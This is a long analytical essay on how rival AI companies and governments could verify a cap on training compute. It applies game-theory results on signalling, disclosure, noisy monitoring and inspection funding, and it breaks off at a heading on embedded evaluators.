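An ordinary party gains from joining the cheaper agreement, even with a 13% chance that its partner will cheat successfully. But A learns nothing about B's type when B joins, because a tempted party wants to join even more than an ordinary one does. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) discusses two ways in which institutions might influence states, as commitments and as costly signals. Joining this agreement doesn't signal good intentions, and it does little to commit a tempted party.

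The parties' beliefs about one another also determine whether they reach an agreement at all. If ordinary parties thought that more than about 28% of their potential partners were tempted, they would refuse the cheaper deal too. A signal that lowered their estimate from 30% to 20% would therefore be valuable.

An entry fee could not distinguish ordinary parties from tempted ones, because tempted parties would pay any fee that ordinary parties would accept. Suppose that paying the fee convinced others that a party was ordinary, so that they monitored it only at the 32% level. An ordinary party would gain 0.64 over racing from a deal with another ordinary party, while a tempted party that paid the fee and then cheated would gain 1.18.

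A refundable deposit works better. If each party forfeited a deposit worth about 1.7 when caught cheating, even a tempted party would comply at the 32% level, and everyone would get 1.64. As in the tied-hands case, the deposit would change what a tempted party does without revealing who is tempted. Like any heavy penalty, it would also make false findings more harmful to compliant parties. For A, B and C, the deposit could be chips held in escrow.

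### How rivals interpret silence

Some private information is easier to reveal than an intention. B could open its purchase records to show how many undeclared chips it has. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each explained why a party that can prove such a fact may reveal it without being forced to.

Suppose that B has between 0 and 100,000 undeclared chips, that A considers every number in this range equally likely, and that B wants A's estimate to be as low as possible. If B says nothing, A might start by assuming the average, 50,000. But B would show its records if it had fewer than that, so A can infer from B's silence that it has between 50,000 and 100,000, or 75,000 on average. B would then prefer to show its records if it had 60,000, too. The same reasoning continues until B would stay silent only if it had the full 100,000, so A takes silence to mean that B has that many. This process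 is called unravelling.

The argument depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI companies.

Disclosure may harm the party that discloses, as Jovanovic pointed out in 1982. If opening its records exposed secrets that B valued as much as lowering A's estimate by 10,000 chips, B would stay silent whenever it had more than 80,000 chips. A would then estimate that a silent B had about 90,000.

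A party may also have no proof to show, and others can't always tell whether it does. Dye studied this problem in 1985. If one company in five had lost the relevant records, a company with more than about 69,000 undeclared chips could stay silent and pass for one that had lost its records. A would have to assume that any silent company had about 69,000 undeclared chips, which is unfair to a company that has none but lacks the records to prove it. The problem is likely to be common in compute verification, because it is hard to document that something does not exist.

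The ability to disclose can hurt the party that has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the informed party does not want all its information revealed, for instance because the other side would use it to drive a harder bargain. In some equilibria, that party is worse off than if it had no evidence to show, while in others it does as well as if it could have committed in advance to what it would reveal.

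A true disclosure can also be selective. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each option by its worst possible result. The second player truthfully commits to one of its later choices, which rules out a bad result and makes the first player switch options. This raises the second player's payoff from 2 to 3. B could similarly choose which facts about its plans to prove, without lying to A.

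### Revealing only if the other side does

Unravelling can also fail because one piece of evidence reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory. Country 2 may be strong or weak, and it has a vulnerability in one of two places. If country 1 sent inspectors to measure country 2's strength, they would also discover where the vulnerability is.

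In a hypothetical example, the territory is worth 1, and each country would lose 0.1 by fighting a war. Country 2 would win 60% of the time if strong and 30% if weak. Country 1 thinks that country 2 is probably weak, so it offers 0.2, the least that a weak country would accept. If country 2 is strong, it expects 0.5 from a war and refuses. It could get an offer of 0.5 by admitting inspectors. But if it would then lose 0.2 to an attack on the weak point, it would be left with only 0.3. It therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight a war that better information could have prevented.

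Both countries would do better if country 2 could reveal its private information on the condition that country 1 had already committed to offer 0.6 and not exploit the weak point. Country 2 would get 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, notes that this condition would be unnecessary if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. Narrow inspections aim to make such proof possible.

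In the general version, disclosure depends on what every party has committed to.

1. Each party submits a binding set of rules for what it will reveal and do, depending on the rules that the others submit.
2. If everyone has submitted the agreed rules, they all reveal their private information to one another and act as agreed.
3. If one party has submitted different rules, the others share their information among themselves, keep it from that party and punish it.

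DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such rules can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect under the harshest punishment. This includes every efficient outcome, where no party could do better without another doing worse. If parties could not verify each other's disclosures, an agreement would also have to give no party a reason to lie about its type, which rules out some efficient outcomes.

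Each party's decision is circular, since each waits to see whether the other will reveal its private information. If computer programs make the decisions, each can simulate the other, but the simulations might never end. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore have the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared random signal so that they do so at the same time. This ends the simulations but lets a party gain slightly by cheating. If the probability is 1%, by their formula, cheating can gain a party at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

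The parties need a much stronger commitment than a promise to reciprocate. Each must prove that its published rules control what it will do, and be unable to override them after seeing the other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems can do this today. Even for programs, sharing the code that makes the commitment could expose the private information stored with it. They suggest, among other options, letting copies of two AI agents examine each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if either tries to send out anything forbidden.

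A, B and C could approximate part of this by giving their records to an auditor who released nothing until all three sets were complete. That would prevent A from collecting B's information and then withholding its own, but A could still use what it had learned, and its board could still vote to ignore an earlier commitment.

The method also works only for information that a party can prove. B cannot prove what its directors would decide in future, because they could change their minds or be replaced, so it can only make breaking the promise expensive. An AI agent whose code fully determined its choices, by contrast, might be able to show a rival how it would act in a given situation.

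## Repeated dealings and partial disclosure

B's directors cannot prove what they will decide next year, but A can make next year's benefits depend on what B does now. In the monthly game at the start, two racing companies kept the cap because a breach would have ended their cooperation for good. Each company could see a breach as soon as the month was over. When the evidence is noisier, a company that punishes its rival after every alarm will sometimes punish it for a breach that didn't happen.

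### Agreements that end by mistake

Suppose A and B each get 3 in a round when both keep the cap and 1 when both race. A company that breaks the cap alone gets 4 in that round. After each round, the verifier reports whether it found anything. It raises an alarm with probability q = 0.4 if there was a breach and f = 0.05 if there wasn't. After the first alarm, both companies race forever.

As before, d is the weight a company gives to the next round relative to this one. Let v be what the agreement is worth per round, averaged over the future with those weights. If both companies always comply,

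v = (1 − d) × 3 + d × [(1 − f) × v + f × 1]

At a d of 0.9, v is 2.38. A company that breaks the cap once and then returns to compliance can expect 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 2.38 + 0.4 × 1), or 2.05, so it does better to comply. In general, with these payoffs, compliance pays when

d ≥ 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + 2 × (q − f)]

This comes to 0.61. With perfect checks it would be 0.33, so the companies have to care more about the future when the evidence is noisy.

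False alarms also reduce the agreement's value from 3 to 2.38 a round, even though nobody cheats. The first one arrives after 20 rounds on average. Oddly, more patient companies get less from the agreement, because they give more weight to the endless race that follows the first false alarm. At a d of 0.99, the agreement is worth only 1.34 a round.

### Shorter punishments

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that agree to restrict production to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it can fall either because a firm overproduced or because demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, the firms compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then restrict production again.

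In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. They start the price war anyway, because each would begin to overproduce if it expected the others to overlook low prices. The repeated price wars hold the cartel together, though an outsider might take them as a sign that it is failing. Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s imply about one price war a year, each lasting about ten weeks.

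A and B could likewise race for a few rounds after each alarm and then return to the cap. At a d of 0.9, the results are:

| Rounds of racing after an alarm | Does it deter cheating? | Value of the agreement per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – |
| 2 | Yes | 2.84 |
| 5 | Yes | 2.69 |
| 10 | Yes | 2.55 |
| Forever | Yes | 2.38 |

Two rounds are enough, and the companies then spend about 9% of their time racing over false alarms. No fine-tuning of the length can do much better. If every alarm leads to a punishment that hurts both companies equally, the most the agreement can be worth is

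3 − (gain from cheating) × f ÷ (q − f)

or 2.86 here, however patient the companies are. To pass that limit, they need better evidence or a different way of using it.

Parties can punish only on the strongest evidence. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce on a design that he, Abreu and Stacchetti published in 1986, in which firms either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one after each period. Pearce explains that milder punishments triggered by a wider range of signals usually waste more, because the wider range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well.

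The verifier could report only very strong evidence of a breach, of a kind that turns up in 6% of rounds with a breach and 0.1% of rounds without one. The threat of racing permanently after such a report would still deter cheating at a d of 0.9, and the agreement would be worth 2.98 per round.

When a price war ends, firms can return to their earlier prices, but two AI companies that have raced for six months keep the models they trained. Short punishments are therefore less reversible for AI than they appear in the table, and a cap that was sensible before the race may be too high or too low after it.

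The verifier of a training agreement usually knows whose chips set off an alarm, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's cartel cannot tell from a low price who overproduced. If B's chips set off an alarm, B could therefore pay A a fine, and the agreement could continue. A fine of 2.9 per alarm is enough to deter cheating, since a breach raises the chance of paying it by 35 percentage points. False alarms then only move money between the companies, so the agreement keeps its full average value of 3. However, A now profits from alarms about B and so has a reason to provoke them.

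### Accumulating evidence before acting

The rules above respond to each round separately, although three alarms in a year are stronger evidence of a violation than one. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) describe a strategy that accumulates evidence across rounds. Players agree to choose among actions with set probabilities. Each player sees the others' actions but not the probabilities they used, so a single action proves little. The players keep testing whether the record fits the agreement and switch to permanent punishment once it clearly does not. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks an athlete's blood values over time and leads to sanctions when clean behaviour becomes a sufficiently unlikely explanation for them.

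The same method can be applied to the verifier's alarms by keeping a running score that starts at 1.

- After an alarm, the verifier multiplies the score by q ÷ f, or 8.
- After a round with no alarm, it multiplies the score by (1 − q) ÷ (1 − f), or about 0.63.
- The companies start racing when the score reaches 20.

If B complies, the expected value of its score stays at 1. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the agreement lasts. If B cheats in every round from the start, the score reaches 20 after about seven rounds on average, though two alarms in the first four rounds are enough to bring it there.

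When d is 0.9, cheating from the start would be worth about 2.35 a round to B, while complying would be worth at least 2.9. The agreement loses much less to false alarms than it did under the one-alarm rule.

But the score also falls when there are no alarms. After 12 such rounds it is 0.004, and if B starts cheating then, the verifier needs about 17 rounds to catch it. Cheating then gives B about 3.3 a round, more than it can get by complying. The version by Capitaine and colleagues has the same weakness, because it protects only against players who choose a way of cheating at the outset and stick to it. That is the wrong assumption for A, which worries about a rival that complies until its new data centre is ready and then cheats.

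The second version divides the game into blocks and tests each block separately, so compliance in earlier blocks does not offset alarms in later ones. It covers every pattern of cheating but does not cap the chance of a false punishment over the life of the agreement. The table compares the three rules, with blocks of 12 rounds and punishment after three or more alarms in a block.

| Rule | Chance of punishing a company that always complies | Average time to catch a company that always cheats |
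|---|---|---|
| Act on the first alarm | 46% within 12 rounds, certain in the end | 2.5 rounds |
| Running score | At most 5%, ever | About 7 rounds |
| Separate blocks | 2% per block, 33% over 20 blocks | About 13 rounds |

Under block testing, a company that cheats in only one round of a block raises its chance of punishment from 2% to 5%, which may not deter it. Longer blocks give more reliable statistics but leave more room for occasional cheating. A verifier could run both tests at once, using the running score to avoid hasty punishment and the block test, which covers fewer rounds, to catch changes in behaviour, but this would weaken the guarantee each test provides.

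### Why slower reports can help

The block rule makes everyone wait for the evidence. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that such a delay can make cooperation easier. The paper compares three changes: making the players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting the evidence sooner. With perfect monitoring, the three are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, greater patience always makes cooperation easier, but once the players are patient enough, more frequent changes of action and earlier reporting make it harder.

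Delaying reports can help in the alarm example. Suppose the verifier reports every two rounds, and the companies punish only if both rounds produced an alarm. This happens 0.25% of the time if B complies and 2% of the time if B cheats in either round. Because these probabilities are low, the punishment has to be much harsher, but the same threat now deters cheating in both rounds. The companies therefore bear the loss from false alarms only once every two rounds. At a d of 0.99, the agreement's maximum value rises from 2.86 to 2.93 a round.

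B must not learn whether the first round raised an alarm until the second round is over. If B knew that the first round had passed without an alarm, it could cheat in the second without any risk of punishment. A verifier who delayed the results but leaked them would therefore have the disadvantages of delay without deterring B from cheating in the second round.

The scheme needs a d of about 0.97 or more. At 0.9, even permanent racing is too mild a punishment because it happens so rarely. The scheme also assumes that, apart from discounting, a punishment two rounds later hurts as much as an immediate one. A finding that arrives after the response window has closed is useless, so a government that feared a fast breakout would want its reports as soon as possible.

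### Breakouts and end dates

All these schemes deter a breach by threatening later punishment, so they fail if the breach is likely enough to put the violator beyond punishment. In the earlier case, the first alarm led to permanent racing. If one round of cheating also has a 15% chance of winning a decisive lead worth 5 a round forever, whatever the verifier reports, then at a d of 0.9 cheating once is worth 2.47, while complying is still worth 2.38. Cheating is worth more than complying whenever the chance of winning that lead is above about 12%.

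Greater patience doesn't solve the problem, because a patient company also gives more weight to a permanent prize. At d = 0.95, cheating is worth 2.22 and complying 2.03. The milder punishment of two racing rounds is an even weaker deterrent, with cheating worth 3.14 and complying 2.84. If a breakout is a realistic prospect, the verifier has to find the breach before it succeeds, and arrangements about later rounds can't substitute for doing so.

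A known end date is a less serious problem. The argument that cooperation collapses backwards from the twelfth month holds only if the companies are certain that nothing follows. Suppose A and B might renew the agreement each year, but only if there has been no alarm. Ignoring discounting, a renewal chance of about 15% is enough to keep a racing company from cheating in the last month, because another year of restraint is worth much more than one month's gain. This works only if the companies believe that the next agreement would hold too, and it doesn't help if both expect the current agreement to be the last.

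Negotiators should therefore time renewal talks and announcements carefully. Starting talks well before an agreement ends keeps future cooperation valuable to the parties, but if one party announces early that it will not renew, the agreement can break down months before it expires.

### Revealing part of what one knows

Repeated dealings also reveal information, because each side can draw conclusions from what the other does. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was preparing for a long series of negotiations with the Soviet Union. They asked how much a side should use its secret knowledge when using it gives the secret away.

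In one of their examples, two players meet repeatedly. The informed player knows which of two states is true and chooses Top or Bottom. The other player thinks the states are equally likely and chooses Left, Middle or Right. The numbers are the amounts the informed player wins and the other player loses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
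| State 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the players met only once, the informed player would choose Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, for an expected payoff of 2. But that choice reveals the state, so in every later round the other player picks Middle in state 1 or Left in state 2, and the informed player gets 0. Over a long series, the informed player does no better by making choices that don't depend on the state, because the other player then picks Right and the payoff averages 0.

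The best plan reveals only part of the information. At the start, the informed player chooses at random, playing Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, and then repeats that choice forever. The other player assigns state 1 a probability of 3/4 after seeing Top and 1/4 after seeing Bottom. The next table shows the informed player's average payoff at each belief if the informed player reveals nothing more.

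| Other player's belief in state 1 | If it picks Left | If it picks Middle | If it picks Right | What the informed player secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With a belief of 1/4 or 3/4, the other player is too unsure of the state to pick Left or Middle safely, but sure enough of it that Right no longer offers protection. Partial disclosure therefore guarantees the informed player 1 per round, while silence and full disclosure both guarantee 0.

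Aumann and Maschler call this splitting a belief. A signal replaces one belief with several possible ones, whose average, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the original. Here, 1/4 and 3/4 average to 1/2. The informed player can choose how far apart the new beliefs are, but no honest signal can raise the other side's belief on average.

### From conflict to shared gains

This game is zero-sum, but A and B both gain if their agreement survives, so the advice to keep a rival confused doesn't apply to them. The rule about averages still applies, and a partial signal may still do better than revealing everything or nothing.

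For instance, A might think there is a 50% chance that B has a technique that halves the compute it needs, and prefer to leave the agreement if the chance is above 40%. If A learns nothing, it leaves. If a test reveals whether B has the technique, A stays half the time. If the verifier instead uses a less sensitive test, which always clears a company without the technique and clears a company with it two-thirds of the time, B passes 83% of the time. A pass lowers A's estimate to 40%, just low enough for A to stay.

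A gains nothing from this test, because at 40% it is indifferent between staying and leaving. A test that cleared only a third of companies with the technique would lower A's belief to 25% after a pass. A would then prefer to stay, and the agreement would survive 67% of the time. The choice of test determines how the two companies share the gains, so they would have to negotiate it like any other term.

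B cannot run this test on itself, because if it had the technique, it would always report a pass. Sergiu Hart found the general form of this restriction in 1985, when he described the equilibria of repeated games in which one side has private information and the players' interests only partly conflict. An informed party will choose at random between two signals only if it expects to do equally well after either. In Hart's equilibria, the parties can alternate between steps where the informed party reveals a little more and steps where they settle how to continue by a joint lottery that neither can rig. For example, each could name a number, and they would act on whether the sum is odd or even.

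In 2003, Aumann and Hart showed that a long exchange of messages can lead to outcomes that no single message could achieve. These results concern idealised players who don't mind waiting, but they suggest that the parties should not expect to settle everything with one declaration at the start, and that a trusted verifier can send signals that a party could not credibly send itself.

### Disclosure in small steps

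A simpler problem arises when two companies each want to see the other's sensitive records without disclosing their own. If one hands over everything first, the other has no reason to share anything in return.

They can make the exchange safer by dividing it up. Say that revealing a set of records costs a company 1 in lost secrecy and is worth 2 to its rival. In each round, both reveal part of what they have left, and if either fails to do so, the exchange stops for good. Ten equal parts would not work, because nobody would have a reason to deliver the tenth, and then nobody would have a reason to deliver the ninth. The parts have to shrink, so that something worthwhile always remains. If each company reveals a share s of its remaining records in every round, neither gains by stopping as long as

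d × (1 − s) ≥ cost to the sender ÷ value to the receiver

When d is 0.9, each company can reveal up to 44% of its remaining records in each round, and after five rounds both have seen 95% of the other's records. If the records were worth only 1.2 to the rival, the limit would be 7% a round, and the companies would have exchanged just 32% after five rounds. Disclosure is slowest when secrecy is nearly as valuable as reassurance. It is also never complete, which is tolerable for purchase records but not if the last few per cent could contain the hidden cluster.

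The method suits information that comes in pieces of similar value, such as chip inventories by site. It works badly for B's training technique, which may be a single idea that A would understand after hearing half. The companies can at least start with the records that would do the least damage if the other side stopped replying.

Rivals sometimes disclose without any agreement, and how long they keep doing so depends on the state of the race. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project. Neither knows whether the first stage can be solved. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and claim a reward, but disclosure also lets its rival start on the second stage. Alternatively, the firm can keep the solution secret and work on the second stage alone.

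In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success, hides a later one, and gives up if it goes long enough without success. It hides a late success because it hopes that its discouraged rival is about to quit. Early in the race, a firm can therefore infer from its rival's silence that the rival has not succeeded, but later the rival may be hiding a success. If AI companies behave similarly, A should trust B's openness less as the race goes on, and a duty to disclose would be most useful late in the race, when companies stop disclosing voluntarily. The model depends on a reward for being first to disclose, such as a patent, and an AI company that published a training method might get much less.

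### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A company or state that is ahead can also offer disclosure in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, analyses a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, and the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology.

In each period, two states can do research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and benefits the winner at the loser's expense. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, both go back to racing.

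The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. The leader is certain to win the race, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology.

Whether the leader and the laggard accept a deal depends on the gap between them. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up the race even without a deal. When they are worth more, the laggard would keep racing at any distance, and a deal may work only in a middle range of gaps. In one numerical example, a deal is possible only when the gap is two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking, and a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share because it is likely to win anyway. Higher stakes can widen the range because they make the leader more eager to remove even a small risk of losing. When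 Stafford and Trager made losing only a quarter as bad in the same example, the leader would not share at any gap.

In some cases money is the only payment that works, but it can undermine the deal. If the leader pays the laggard to do no research, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this returns to the race before it falls too far behind. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier, so the deal can unravel from the end, like an agreement whose last month is known in advance. Shared knowledge avoids this because, according to the public summary of *The IAEA Solution*, it preserves the laggard's threat to resume racing.

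The deal can last without perfect monitoring. In one variant, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if an accident happens. The laggard may still comply if the final breakthrough is probably a long way off or if accidents are likely and damaging. In another variant, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing to share when the next discovery is due. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the deal ends even though nobody broke it, much as false alarms end the agreement between A and B.

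The title refers to the IAEA and the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the bargain and partly to security guarantees from allies. They also report that the evidence is mixed. Some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, but one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

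The bargain would have to change for A, B and C, because the cap restrains all three, whereas in the model the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stops. If B's technique gave A a reason to leave, B could offer to share its methods after a fixed delay. A delay of a year would preserve some of B's lead and give A a reason to stay. Stafford and Trager similarly suggest that the leader hand over all its research up to a certain date.

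The drawback is that A and C could then get twice as much capability from each permitted FLOP. To keep the limit on capability where it was, the companies would have to lower the cap to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and only B would be worse off, because it already had the technique.

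## Agreements among several companies, auditors and governments

An agreement among more than two parties raises new questions about who pays for the checks, who decides whether a party has cheated, and how many people see each company's secrets.

### Who pays for monitoring

Every compliant party benefits when the verifier catches a cheat, no matter who paid for the inspection, so each has a reason to free-ride by letting the others pay.

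Suppose each inspection of B costs 1 and has an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, and that catching it is worth 5 to each of the other two companies, A and C. The first inspection is worth 1.5 to A alone. The second raises the chance of detection by 21 percentage points, worth 1.05 to A, and the third by 14.7 points, worth 0.74, which is less than it costs. A would therefore pay for at most two. If A paid for two, C would pay for none, although four inspections would maximize their combined gain.

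| Companies watching B | Most inspections that one would pay for alone | Detection probability | Inspections worth paying for jointly | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 2 | 51% |
| 2 | 2 | 51% | 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 2 | 51% | 6 | 88% |

The gap widens as parties join, and even the first two inspections may not happen if each company waits for another to pay.

The parties can solve most of this by setting their contributions in the agreement. Basing contributions on revenue rather than on the number of declared chips would avoid giving companies a small extra reason to hide chips. The burden of imposing penalties is harder to divide. If C sells services to B, for example, C may prefer that A alone stop doing business with B after B breaches the agreement.

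### More parties, more false alarms

If each compliant party has a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n compliant parties in a given quarter is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Parties | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 34% |
| 3 | 14% | 46% |
| 6 | 26% | 71% |

To reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm among six parties to 5%, the verifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.2% per party each quarter. Demanding stronger evidence would do this, but the verifier would then miss more violations. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for compliant and cheating parties, a test that catches 80% of violations at a 5% false-alarm rate catches only about 36% at 0.2%. That is too low to deter the racing company in the first inspection game, where deterrence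 required a detection probability of 50%.

An agreement among several parties can also use several auditors. Suppose three auditors each have the original error rates, and the verifier raises an alarm only if at least two of them find a violation. The false-alarm rate then falls from 5% to 0.7%, and detection rises from 80% to 90%. For six parties, the chance of a false alarm during the year drops from 71% to 16%. These figures assume that the auditors make independent mistakes, and three auditors who all read the same doctored log would do no better than one.

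### One violator or the whole agreement

An agreement among six compliant parties would last just under four quarters on average if any alarm ended it for everyone. If only the accused party were penalized, each company would be wrongly penalized about once in five years, and the others could continue the agreement.

Punishing one company works only if the penalty stops the forbidden run or removes its benefit. In the payoffs at the start, a company that holds back while its rival breaks the cap gets 0, and one that joins the race gets 1. If B paid a fine and kept training, A and C would do better to race too. Cutting off B's chip supply or seizing chips it had placed in escrow could prevent this, but A and C would need help from chip makers or governments.

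The parties also need a rule for deciding whether a breach has happened, because different priors can lead A to leave and C to stay after the same alarm. If the decision had to be unanimous, B could block a finding against itself. If a majority of the other parties could decide, five companies might find the sixth in breach because they wanted its customers. It would be safer to begin with a follow-up inspection by people whom no party employs, then penalize the violator, and end the whole agreement only if the violator refused the inspection or kept training.

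### Developers outside the agreement

A developer that never signed, D, benefits from the others' restraint. How much this matters depends on how far behind D is. The compute in frontier runs has historically doubled every six months. At that rate, D would reach the cap in about 20 months if its largest run is now a tenth of the cap. If its largest run is a quarter of the cap, D would get there in 12 months, just as the agreement between A, B and C expires.

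Outsiders can also do forbidden work for the parties. B, a party, might rent chips from D, an outsider, or fund a training run at D and license the model. Governments already face a version of this problem. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US Commerce Department has added restrictions on access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, because Chinese organisations could rent processors there that they could not buy. A training agreement would need to count compute by who controls the run as well as by who owns the chips.

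An escape clause could release A, B and C if D passed a stated level. That would make the cap easier to sign, but it would also give any party that wanted to leave a reason to exaggerate D's progress. Soviet leaders similarly encouraged American fears about Soviet missiles.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told critics and supporters of pacing that the rules should not come from a few powerful companies in one country. His objection is partly commercial, since a smaller company may suffer from standards that its larger competitors write. But D is unlikely to join an agreement that it considers unfair.

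### Three routes for the evidence

The parties could inspect one another directly, hire a shared auditor, or report to governments that then deal with each other.

| Route | Who sees what | Who pays | How someone could mislead or capture the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to party | Each company sees its rivals' evidence | Each inspecting company | The inspected company selects the evidence; the inspector exaggerates to hurt a rival, or two companies overlook each other's breaches |
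| Shared auditor | The auditor sees everyone's evidence; the parties see only its findings | The parties, by an agreed formula | The auditor wants to keep its contract or win other business; companies limit its access |
| Governments | Each government sees its own companies' evidence and decides what to pass on | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | A government protects its national champion, or depends on the company for expertise |

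If companies all inspect one another, the number of arrangements grows quickly. Three companies need six and six companies need 30, whereas a shared auditor needs one for each company. Mutual inspection also exposes each company's secrets to every competitor. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used public ones. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, they relaxed some external safeguards for the tests and published the results that August, but the tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. The exercise shows that rivals can cooperate on products they have already revealed, which is far easier than opening their training logs to each other.

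A shared auditor reduces the number of people who see the companies' secrets, but puts all the secrets in one place. Funding the audits is also difficult. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, none can free-ride, but the auditors are less independent than if the companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors. With a common fund, however, each company would prefer to contribute less.

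Governments can compel disclosure and punish lies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to send the US Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues would make most information about AI research public. They argue that the leading companies in the US and China already know the general technical trends, so publishing them would change little. But they think some details of new breakthroughs should go only to the government. By that standard, the public could see A's finding that B was within the cap, but not B's technique.

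Sharing evidence among governments increases the risk of a leak. If each of ten national institutes had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance that at least one leaked it would be about 18%, possibly without anyone knowing which. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the two countries' government AI institutes freely share evaluation standards and definitions of an incident, decide case by case on detailed test methods, and by default withhold the results of tests on unreleased models, proprietary details and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. She warns that careless sharing could lead companies to stop cooperating where the law does not require it. Her proposal suits general cooperation on safety, but verifying a compute cap would depend heavily on proprietary records, which she would withhold by default.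 Governments could instead exchange only their findings, if each trusted the others' inspectors.

### When proof gives away its source

A government that knows a state is violating an agreement may keep quiet, because publishing the proof can reveal the spy, intercepted line or sensor that detected the violation, and the state can then cut off that source. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma.

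Losing a secret source could outweigh the gain from exposing one violation. Suppose that inspections have a 25% chance of detecting cheating and a secret source has an independent 20% chance. Together they have a 40% chance, above the 32% that deterred the follower in Gan's model. If A publishes what its source found, A loses the source and the chance of detection falls back to 25%, which makes the next breach profitable. But if A keeps the source secret, the source will not deter a rival that doesn't suspect it exists.

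Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can ease the dilemma if it can keep secrets. A passes the tip to the verifier in confidence, the verifier sends its own inspectors, and the public case is based on what they find. The inspectors should not go straight to the right warehouse, or B will guess that someone informed on it. If the verifier already visits ten randomly chosen sites a month, one more visit reveals little. But a government that supplies the tips can choose which violations the inspectors hear about, so the verifier needs sources in more than one country.

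When information is about a company, its source is often an employee. If only four engineers could have seen a log entry, revealing it comes close to naming the whistleblower.

### The letter and Amodei's three steps

The proposals and promises of 2026 use parts of all three routes. In the July letter, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not call for a pause. The Decoder lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories. The comments published with the letter differ widely. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan was better than panic in a crisis. The letter disclosed no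 company's private information. It is useful as evidence mainly because it makes support for coordination public, which may make the companies slightly more confident in one another.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. Finally, governments, including authoritarian ones, would make verified international agreements. The law firm Holland & Knight says the limits in the second step could cover training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. It calls the third step the most distant and speculative. The first step is the only one that can begin without an agreement between competitors and the only one under way.

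### Embedded evaluators

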